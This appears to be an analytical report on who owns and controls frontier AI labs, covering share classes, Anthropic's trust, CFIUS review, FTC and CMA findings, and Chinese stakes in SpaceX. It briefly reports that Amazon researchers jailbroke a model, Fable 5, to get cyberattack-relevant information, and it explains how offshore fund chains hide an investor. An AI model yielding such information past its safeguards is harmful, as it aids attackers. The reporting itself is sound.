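Anthropic's May announcement doesn't mention board seats, observer seats or access to technical information for any of these investors. Most such announcements leave out contract terms, so an investor such as GIC could have an observer seat or nothing beyond its shares.

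### What the prospectus revealed

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two main kinds of share that carry a claim on profits. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares have almost no voting rights. The Class N holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

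Most of those partners are American. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the projected holdings of the two largest, Amazon and Google. An amended filing in November named a foreign partner, TSMC Partners, Ltd., an investment subsidiary of the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It is one of seven technology companies to which Anthropic arranged to sell $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, and the other six are American. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) lists all seven. Google's part was about $10 billion, which left about $16 billion for TSMC Partners and the other five American companies.

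A prospectus can omit stakes like GIC's. American rules require it to name directors, senior executives, shareholders who are selling in the offering, and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. In a company worth $1 trillion, a state fund can own tens of billions of dollars in shares and stay below that threshold.

The contracts attached to the prospectus may give more detail on investors' rights. Rijo (2026) counted 33 exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, including an investors' rights agreement. In a start-up, such an agreement typically sets out which shareholders receive regular financial reports and which can make the company register their shares for sale. Many of those rights lapse when the company lists. Rijo found large parts of the commercial contracts blacked out, which American rules allow for confidential terms that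 are not material to investors.

### OpenAI

SoftBank has the largest known foreign stake in any frontier lab. It agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, and by the end of that year it said it owned about 11% of the company. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which it expected to bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%.

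The public knows these figures largely because SoftBank is listed in Tokyo and has to explain large investments to its shareholders. MGX, which has no such duty, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024, but neither company announced the size of MGX's stake. This difference in disclosure has little to do with which investor matters more to American security.

The New York Times' *Absent From the SpaceX and OpenAI I.P.O.s?* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had also barred Chinese investors from its private funding rounds, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions. Three people told the paper that OpenAI would probably do the same when it sold shares to the public. OpenAI had not given its reasons, and it was unclear whether the Trump administration had any part in the decision.

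### xAI and its absorption into SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI took more Gulf money than Anthropic would reportedly accept. In December 2024 it named MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding among the investors in a $6 billion round. The Qatari fund and MGX invested again in a $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, became a shareholder by investing $3 billion, less than two years after Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers as a security risk.

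xAI's foreign investors no longer own shares in xAI itself, because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought it on 2 February 2026 and paid in SpaceX shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so a 1% stake in xAI became a stake of about 0.2% in the combined company, whose business also includes rockets, spy satellites and the Starlink internet service.

The merger also made every existing SpaceX shareholder a part-owner of a frontier lab. These shareholders had bought into a rocket company, some of them years earlier and through middlemen, and xAI could not choose among them.

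### The alleged Chinese stakes in SpaceX

Three days after the merger, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about reports that SpaceX had secretly allowed investment from China. They mentioned the purchase of xAI as a further reason for concern. In the letter, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published, they asked the Pentagon to answer 11 questions by 20 February, including how many SpaceX shares investors with Chinese ties held, whether those investors could see non-public information, and whether the Pentagon had worked with CFIUS on the matter.

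The senators relied on reporting by ProPublica and the *Financial Times*, and on the court records behind some of it, rather than investigating the stakes themselves. The most important witness is Iqbaljit Kahlon, a SpaceX investor close to the company's leadership, who testified in a Delaware lawsuit. Kaplan and Elliott (2025), in *How Elon Musk's SpaceX Secretly Allows Investment From China*, quote Kahlon's account that SpaceX prefers to avoid Chinese investors because it is a defence contractor, but finds them "acceptable" if they come through offshore vehicles. According to court filings cited in the letter, Kahlon had repeatedly moved money from China through the Caribbean to buy SpaceX stakes. ProPublica later reported, based on newly unsealed records, that some Chinese investors were on SpaceX's own list of shareholders.

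The letter also describes a 2021 deal in which investors from the Chinese-owned LEO Group tried to put $50 million into SpaceX, reportedly after insiders had advised them not to disclose the company's name. The deal became public, and SpaceX cancelled it because the company was uncomfortable with the publicity.

Kahlon's testimony is good evidence that Chinese money reached SpaceX, since he gave it under oath and his business was selling access to the shares. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese investors influence the company. Warren and Kim themselves wrote that no public information shows what percentage Chinese investors own or whether any of them has a say in running the company.

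Neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX appears to have answered the letter publicly. An earlier letter from House Democrats, sent after ProPublica's first report, also appears to have received no public answer. ProPublica wrote in October 2025 that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had taken any action.

In June 2026, ProPublica obtained a private list of SpaceX investors by going to court. *Before SpaceX IPO, Investors in China Secretly Acquired Stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) identifies at least a dozen with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. They invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021 through Tomales Bay Capital, an American middleman firm. One overseas investor was a businessman with ties to Chinese military contractors, and an entity linked to Qatar's royal family also held a stake. The version republished by Asia Times includes David Su, co-founder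 of a Beijing venture capital firm, whose company put $15 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020.

The list supports the claim that people in China held stakes in SpaceX and gives some idea of their size. SpaceX was worth tens of billions of dollars in those years, so even a $40 million investment bought a small fraction of 1%. SpaceX's rocket technology makes it a TID US business, so even a stake that small could come under review if it brought access to technical information or a board seat. Nothing published so far shows that any of these stakes brought either.

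### How a chain of funds hides an owner

Suppose an investor in Shanghai wants shares in a private American lab without the lab knowing. The investor sets up a company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public can't freely look up a company's owners. That company buys into a Cayman Islands fund, which invests in a Delaware fund with an American manager. The Delaware fund then buys the lab's shares. It is the only part of the chain that appears on the lab's list of shareholders, and it appears under an American name.

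Each participant in the chain can see about one step in either direction. The lab knows the Delaware fund, and the fund's manager knows that some of the money came from the Cayman Islands. Only the people who set up the first company may know who is behind it. The *Financial Times*, as Warren and Kim quote it, described a similar route into Musk's companies, through offshore entities and then American funds with Western private equity managers. Some of the investors on ProPublica's list are also shell companies whose final owners remain hidden.

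Resale makes tracing even harder. A private company can usually stop a shareholder from selling its shares to an outsider. But if the Shanghai investor sells the British Virgin Islands company, the lab's shares stay in the Delaware fund's name, so the lab has no sale to refuse. Middlemen also set up companies whose only asset is a block of a lab's shares and sell stakes in those companies. A ban like the one OpenAI reportedly imposed works on investors who apply under their own names, but it can't stop a buyer several layers down unless OpenAI makes every fund in the chain identify its backers.

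A company registered offshore can still have a publicly known owner, as TSMC Partners does in the British Virgin Islands. Knowing who manages a fund, however, isn't enough to identify whose money it invests. SoftBank's first Vision Fund took about $45 billion from the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, although SoftBank bought its OpenAI shares mainly through a second fund, which invests SoftBank's own capital.

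Much of this concealment is also legal, and the Treasury's exception for investment funds keeps many passive foreign backers out of CFIUS's reach. ProPublica found that companies must report Chinese investment without being asked only in limited circumstances, and that no firm rule defines how much is too much. CFIUS may have no reason to open a case and ask for investors' names when a small stake is bought through an American fund.

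No comparable court record exists for Anthropic or OpenAI. The evidence on SpaceX exists because a lawsuit brought Kahlon's testimony into court and ProPublica fought to unseal documents. Without similar litigation, outsiders could not tell whether anyone holds hidden stakes in the other labs.

### What changes when a lab lists its shares

SpaceX's shares began trading in June 2026 and Anthropic's on 19 November. In a public offering, underwriting banks collect orders and decide who gets shares, so the company can still exclude some investors. Chan reported for Bloomberg, in *Chinese, HK investors banned from SpaceX IPO on security grounds*, that SpaceX's banks had instructions to refuse orders from mainland China and Hong Kong, citing American restrictions on exporting critical technology. The Star's *SpaceX IPO curbs seen as baseless* (2026), a critical article from *China Daily*, identifies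 the restrictions as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern arms exports.

The ban went further than the law seems to require. Arms-export rules control who receives technical information, which small public shareholders don't receive. As Elliott and Kaplan note, America heavily regulates Chinese investment in its military contractors but does not ban it. Bankers in the region told the *Times* that this was probably the first major American offering to shut out investors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

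Such a ban also applies only to the offering. Once trading starts, a Hong Kong investor whose order the underwriters refused can normally buy the same shares through a broker without SpaceX's approval. Unlike a private company, a listed one mostly doesn't choose its direct shareholders. But shares bought on an exchange rarely come with rights that CFIUS could review.

Large holdings become easier to see after a company goes public. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, and say whether they hope to influence the company. Investment managers with more than $100 million in American-listed shares must also publish their holdings every quarter. Several sovereign wealth funds, including GIC and Mubadala, already file these quarterly reports. The first ones to cover Anthropic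 are due in mid-February 2027 and could show how many Class A shares those funds hold.

Several kinds of holding will still escape disclosure. The 5% rule covers only voting shares, so a large block of Class N shares doesn't trigger it. The quarterly reports name the manager rather than the people whose money it invests. The company itself will also find it harder to identify small holders, because brokers hold most listed shares for their customers in the name of a central depository. The Shanghai investor in the earlier example could sell the chain of companies and buy shares openly on the exchange, and Anthropic might know no more about its shareholder than before.

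### Has CFIUS looked at any of these stakes?

No lab or investor appears to have disclosed a CFIUS filing on any of these stakes. Even Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees CFIUS, had to ask the Pentagon in February 2026 whether anyone had assessed the SpaceX stakes.

For most of the known stakes, the parties probably had no duty to file. No state fund is known to hold close to 25% of a lab's votes, the level at which it would have to file. Anthropic announced its May 2026 round 15 days before the Commerce Department's June letter. If GIC, MGX and Temasek had signed by the time of the announcement, as it suggests, the letter came too late for the licence-based duty to apply to them. They may still have filed voluntarily to get safe harbour.

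## How do share classes and boards decide what an investor can do?

A lab's charter may already deny investors most of the power over the company that shares can carry, before any government reviews a foreign buyer. This founding document, which a company files with its home state, sets the classes of share, which of them carry votes and who elects the directors. Anthropic has five classes of share and calls its arrangement "novel" in its prospectus.

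| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
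| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses some of the company's directors. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote, which also covers other matters put to shareholders as a whole.

Anthropic published these terms in October 2026 and kept revising the prospectus. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day before the company set its price. The revisions did not change the voting split. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus for the same 50.1% and reports that the trust still elects a majority of the board.

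### What a tenth of the voting shares buys

Suppose a sovereign wealth fund buys 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund gets 4.99%. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company's stock in non-voting shares, which leaves at most 72% for Class A. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reports that the whole company is worth about $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, counting shares not yet issued. At the final offer price of $83, the fund's stake would cost roughly $100 billion.

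The fund would own about 7% of Anthropic but hold about 5% of the general vote. It could not decide the outcome with those votes, because the founders' single Class F share carries a majority by itself. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that owners of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", so it can omit some protections that other listed companies must offer, such as a majority of independent directors.

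The fund also can't decide who sits on the board. It can vote on only three of the seven seats, where the founders outvote it, and the trust elects the other four. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the founders can together elect every director.

The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg puts these at about 240 million for each founder, or nearly 1.7 billion in all. The public bought 1.127 billion in the offering, according to Anthropic's closing notice (2026).

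The fund's votes would count for more in two situations. First, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The fund's 10% of Class A would then also carry 10% of the Class F votes, raising its share of the general vote from 4.99% to 10%. Second, the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, which leaves Class A with the entire general vote. The fund could then hold 10% of that vote, about twice the share it bought, but it would still have no say over the trust's four directors.

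Shareholders can also sue, whether or not their shares carry votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Delaware law lets a shareholder of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce this duty if it holds at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Almost any sovereign fund that owns Anthropic shares could meet that threshold.

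### How a Class N share gets its vote

Class N shares earn the same profits as Class A shares and generally convert to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon can't vote its 14.6% in board elections, however long it holds the shares, but a pension fund that bought them could. A partner can't get around the limit by selling to its own subsidiary, because shares transferred to an affiliate don't gain votes.

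A partner's shares could end up with a foreign investor Anthropic did not choose. Google agreed to buy 135.1 million Class N shares for about $10 billion alongside the public offering, according to Dina. If Google later sold those shares to a Gulf fund, the fund would normally receive 135.1 million votes that Google never had. CFIUS might still have no jurisdiction, since votes are not among the three rights that bring a small stake under review.

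Sales of this kind reduce the other Class A holders' share of the general vote, but not the founders'. Suppose a company has 100 shares, 65 of them Class A and 35 Class N. An investor with 6.5 Class A shares has a tenth of the class and 4.99% of the general vote. If the partners sell all their shares to outsiders, all 100 shares are Class A, and the investor's share of the general vote falls to 3.2%, while the founders still have 50.1%.

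Class N holders do vote where the law requires it. Delaware generally gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm the special rights of that class, even if its shares are otherwise non-voting. Amazon and Google would have a great deal of weight in such a vote, but they could use it only to resist a change to the terms of their own shares, not to pick a director or replace the chief executive.

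### The trust and its directors

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as an addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation may weigh its mission against profit, but shareholders ordinarily elect them. Anthropic therefore gave the trustees a special class of shares that would let them elect more directors over time. Zinner dates their right to elect four directors, the current number, to February 2026, under the charter Anthropic had as a private company. One of the four seats has an additional approval requirement.

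Investors have no part in choosing the trustees. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Four of the five positions are filled. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

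A foreign investor that wanted to influence the majority of the board would therefore have to win over the trustees. It can't vote them out, and they own no shares it could buy. Even with their support, its influence would be limited. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can choose the people who supervise the chief executive, and they can give advice.

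The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company before its listing, lists three sitting directors chosen by the trust and one empty seat, which Jay Kreps left in May and the trust had not filled by early October. That left three trust directors on a board of six, and under the rules of the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. During those months the trust's directors could not outvote the rest of the board, although the trustees could have changed that by filling the seat.

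Before Anthropic was listed, the holders of its voting preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. That director's refusal could trigger protections against dilution when the company issued certain kinds of stock. In the listed company, the general vote fills all three seats outside the trust's control, and the founders decide that vote. Private investors as a group, including foreign funds, therefore had more formal power over the board in September 2026 than they have now.

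### Who can overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together decide what an investor can do. The founders would act through their Class F share. The employees would probably act through Class E, which has votes on only a few matters and no other obvious use.

The power appears to be new, or at least newly written into the charter. loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the version Anthropic adopted in September. The trust's share could become an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. But when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it mentioned "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished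 as of early October, and loops presumed that it contained this mechanism.

AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter in which one of the thresholds was 85% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred shares and the trust's own shares. Partners without votes therefore could not help to reach 85%, but any group of voting investors with more than 15% could block that route. If Mowshowitz is right about the new rules, outside shareholders have lost that role, and a foreign fund could neither help to remove the trust nor protect it from the founders.

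The balance would shift again if the founders left, because Class F lapses when too few of them remain. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose four directors, while scattered public shareholders would elect the other three. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but considers it a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

### OpenAI's foundation and SpaceX's founder

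OpenAI has a simpler way to keep investors from choosing its directors. Under the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that builds the models. The foundation owned about 26% of that company at the time, slightly less than Microsoft, but its power over the board doesn't depend on its stake. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI but can't elect any directors.

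Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have no shares in Anthropic, the foundation has a stake that gains value when OpenAI does. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI's board when the restructuring took effect, whereas Zinner describes Anthropic's trustees as separate from Anthropic's board. As a charity, the foundation answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. They were concerned with whether the charity would keep its purpose and assets, and the investors' nationality had little to do with it.

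Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Before the merger, press reports put his holding at about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, because some of his shares carry extra votes. On those figures, everyone else held 58% of the equity and 21% of the votes, so an outsider with 10% of the equity would have had about 3.6% of the votes if all outside shares had equal voting rights. The merger and the stock-market listing will have changed these numbers.

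A 10% holder is unlikely to win a vote at either Anthropic or SpaceX. At Anthropic, most of the seven founders must agree before they can use their majority, and even then they can't elect the trust's directors. At SpaceX, Musk's majority could elect the whole board, so a foreign government seeking influence would gain far more from a good relationship with him than from a larger shareholding. xAI was once a public benefit corporation too, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024.

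### Do the charters limit foreign owners?

Some American companies restrict foreign shareholders' votes in their charters. Federal law requires US citizens to hold at least 75% of the votes in an American airline, and the big carriers' charters or bylaws suspend the votes of foreign-held shares above the limit. No comparable limit applies to AI labs.

Anthropic groups shareholders into classes by their relationship to the company, regardless of nationality. It describes Class A and Class N shares on the cover of its prospectus as identical except in voting and conversion, and mentions no separate terms there for foreigners. A Singaporean holder of Class A shares has the same vote as a Californian one. Taiwan's TSMC Partners received the same non-voting shares as the American companies that bought alongside it.

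The reported exclusions of Saudi and Chinese investors at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX apply when shares are sold. Unlike the restrictions in an airline's charter, they don't bind the next owner of the shares. CFIUS can also impose limits as a condition of approval, including government-approved directors, but it does so deal by deal.

### Did security review produce these structures?

Avoiding CFIUS review is a poor explanation for Anthropic's limits on investors' votes. A small stake with ordinary votes and no other rights doesn't come under review, but an observer seat can trigger review even if the investor has no votes. A lab trying to avoid CFIUS would concentrate on the contracts it signs with investors.

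Amazon and Google, the main holders of the non-voting Class N shares, are also American, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction over their purchases. Competition is a better explanation than CFIUS review for why the shares carry no votes. In the prospectus, as Dina quotes it, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Few companies would want a competitor voting on their directors. American merger law gives both sides another reason to prefer non-voting shares, because large purchases of voting shares can require advance notice to the competition authorities and purchases of non-voting shares generally don't.

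Whatever its purpose, the share structure affects security review. Because Class A shares are capped at 49.9% of Anthropic's general vote, a state-owned fund would need just over half of them to reach 25%, the level at which it must file. That would cost roughly $500 billion at the offer price. The charter therefore makes one of the two compulsory filing rules almost irrelevant to Anthropic, but it doesn't affect the other, which is based on export licences. The founders' majority also makes it hard for any investor to gain control through a dominant minority of the votes, although a contractual veto could still amount to control.

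The public explanations for Anthropic's trust and founders' share don't mention CFIUS. In the prospectus, Anthropic presents the trust as a way to make sure that managers balance profit with the company's public purpose. For the founders' share, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan, who said it would help to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes the share as a safeguard for the safety mission and compares it to the founders' arrangement at Palantir, the data-analysis company. A company might keep quiet about advice it had received in a confidential process, so the omission doesn't prove that CFIUS played no part. But the timing fits the public reasons better. Anthropic designed the trust by 2023, before Mubadala, GIC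 or MGX had bought in, and it created the founders' share just as it was about to admit public shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit dates from 2015, three years before FIRRMA.

That leaves founder control and protection of the mission, which are hard to separate because the founders see themselves as the mission's guardians. Founder control is the more ordinary explanation. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Most of them had no comparable mission to protect. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that without special shares, the founders' combined stake would have given them only a limited voice after the listing.

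Mission protection is most convincing as an explanation for the trust, since the founders gave up the choice of four directors to create it and gained no votes in return. It can also explain part of Class F. The trust has no vote on general matters, so without Class F the public shareholders could have outvoted the founders on a merger or a change to the charter. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them keep control while they do so. But if protecting the mission had been the only aim, Anthropic could have given those general votes to the trust. Instead, it gave them to the founders and, on Mowshowitz's reading, also let the founders and employees overrule the trust.

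## How much influence do strategic investors have?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. They can't vote for any of its directors, but Anthropic depends on computing power it buys from both. They are strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers or competitors, and much of their influence doesn't come from their shares. Three other American companies are in a similar position: Microsoft, which rents out computing power, and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom.

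### Why CFIUS doesn't review them

CFIUS can review an investment only if the investor is foreign. An American company counts as foreign if a foreigner controls it, but not merely because foreigners own some of its shares. Broadcom, for example, was based in Singapore in 2018, when President Trump blocked its bid for Qualcomm. It then moved its legal home to the United States, and in November 2026 it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock as a domestic investor.

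Competition authorities can examine these investments for harm to competition, whatever the investor's nationality. They include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department in the United States, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Britain, and the European Commission in the European Union. If a cloud company learned a lab's secrets through its investment, the authorities would ask whether the company could use those secrets against rivals, and would leave the security of the secrets to others.

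### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent) to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the contracts and internal documents as they stood in September 2024. The agency blacked out company names and often attributed a term only to "at least one" partnership, so readers can't always tell whose contract contained which term. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

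In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the lab's management. At least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees.

The cloud companies also learned about the labs' business and technology. One received weekly revenue figures and news about customers, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Several partnerships gave the investor access to core technology, such as the models. One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would teach it how to build frontier models while its own could not yet compete. Some engineers worked inside the partner company, and one respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

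Amazon, Google and Microsoft got their access through ordinary commercial terms, but a foreign investor with the same access might well have come under CFIUS review, at least if the models counted as a critical technology.

Some partnerships were more exclusive than others. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a better version for its own customers.

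The labs also promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' services. Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was $4 billion, and a September 2023 contract committed Anthropic to spending $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. One cloud company listed expected cloud spending as its first reason for investing. It also saw little risk, because it could resell the computers or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

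Leaving a cloud provider is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design AI chips that customers can use only through their clouds, so a lab that writes software for those chips would have to rewrite some of it to leave.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in". Two commissioners supported part of the report and dissented from the rest in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025). Ferguson became the agency's chairman later that month.

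### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

Microsoft had no representative at OpenAI's board meetings during the crisis of November 2023. It never used its earlier right to appoint a director, and a new contract removed that right in January 2023. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both companies' boards for over three years but left OpenAI's in March 2023.

On 17 November, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, got less than an hour's notice before the public announcement. Two days later Microsoft hired Altman, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and on 21 November the board agreed to reinstate him.

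The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the best account of Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI, because the CMA read both companies' internal documents. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had organised much of the pressure for his return. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board through Altman but did not have the decisive say on it.

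Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while British and American authorities were looking into the partnership. Giving up this right reduced Microsoft's access to information less than it might seem. According to the FTC, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that regular meetings with stakeholders would take place.

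### The British rulings

The CMA has examined all three partnerships and referred none of them for an in-depth investigation. Under British law, it can investigate a deal only if the deal brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, and above it is "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy. The British business must also be large enough, by turnover or share of supply. The CMA normally has four months to act.

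| Partnership | Decision | Main question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Was the British business large enough? | No, so no ruling on influence |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Had Microsoft gained de facto control? | No |

The Google ruling is the only one to find that an investor lacked influence. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that Google had no votes or board seat, and that other investors had the same or similar rights to consult Anthropic's management. Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA did not learn of them until April 2024, when it was investigating Amazon.

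According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon could consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and raise concerns with them. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Anthropic had to tell Amazon about a possible change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. The CMA thought consultation rights could contribute to material influence. It didn't decide whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any UK market was under 25%.

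Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but by 2023 it was too late for the CMA to review that. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since risen to de facto control, a higher standard. It found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI and used it to align OpenAI's plans with its own, but did not determine OpenAI's policy.

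Much of that influence came from supplying computing power. The CMA found that being OpenAI's exclusive supplier let Microsoft put significant pressure on it, and had at times limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA also considered a collaboration proposed in 2023 with a software company that competed with Microsoft. OpenAI discussed it with Microsoft, and it did not go ahead. But OpenAI reached a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and obtained bank credit. In January 2025, Microsoft also agreed to let OpenAI buy more computing power elsewhere, which reduced its dependence and helped persuade the CMA that Microsoft did not control it.

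### The arrangements in late 2026

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms under which OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. OpenAI can therefore choose its suppliers more freely than it could when the CMA ruled, but it has also committed to buy far more from Microsoft.

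Anthropic's suppliers have put in more money and become more numerous since the FTC study.

| Company | What Anthropic gets from it | Disclosed or reported money |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing and chips | At least $13 billion invested by June 2026 |
| Google | Cloud computing and chips | About $10 billion of shares in November 2026; up to $10 billion more available |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | $5 billion committed in late 2025 |
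| Nvidia | Chips | $10 billion committed in late 2025 |
| Broadcom | Computing equipment and financing | About $1 billion of shares in November 2026 |

Fortune (2026) reported the commitments by Microsoft and Nvidia, and a contractual cap of 15% on Google's stake in Anthropic. In April 2026, Google had committed up to another $40 billion, $10 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones. According to Zinner, the shares Google bought in November used half of the $20 billion then still available. AMD, another chip maker, paid $2.5 billion for shares under a similar arrangement tied to the delivery and use of its chips.

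Broadcom's position is unusual because it supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money for the rent and now owns some of its shares. Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers set the conditions for drawing on their financing and the consequences of a missed payment. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't prove that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### Amazon and the June 2026 order

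The clearest recent case of an investor affecting a lab involved a warning from Amazon rather than shares or supply contracts. Anthropic released a public model, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, after Amazon's warning, the Commerce Department had imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that gave them information usable in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call already scheduled to discuss something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Jassy spoke to Bessent that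 day and said that the hacking abilities of other labs' models were also a concern. The account of the calls comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the contact sound more deliberate. Its unnamed sources said Amazon called officials on the night of 11 June to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. A source told Reuters that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns (Arab News, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026).

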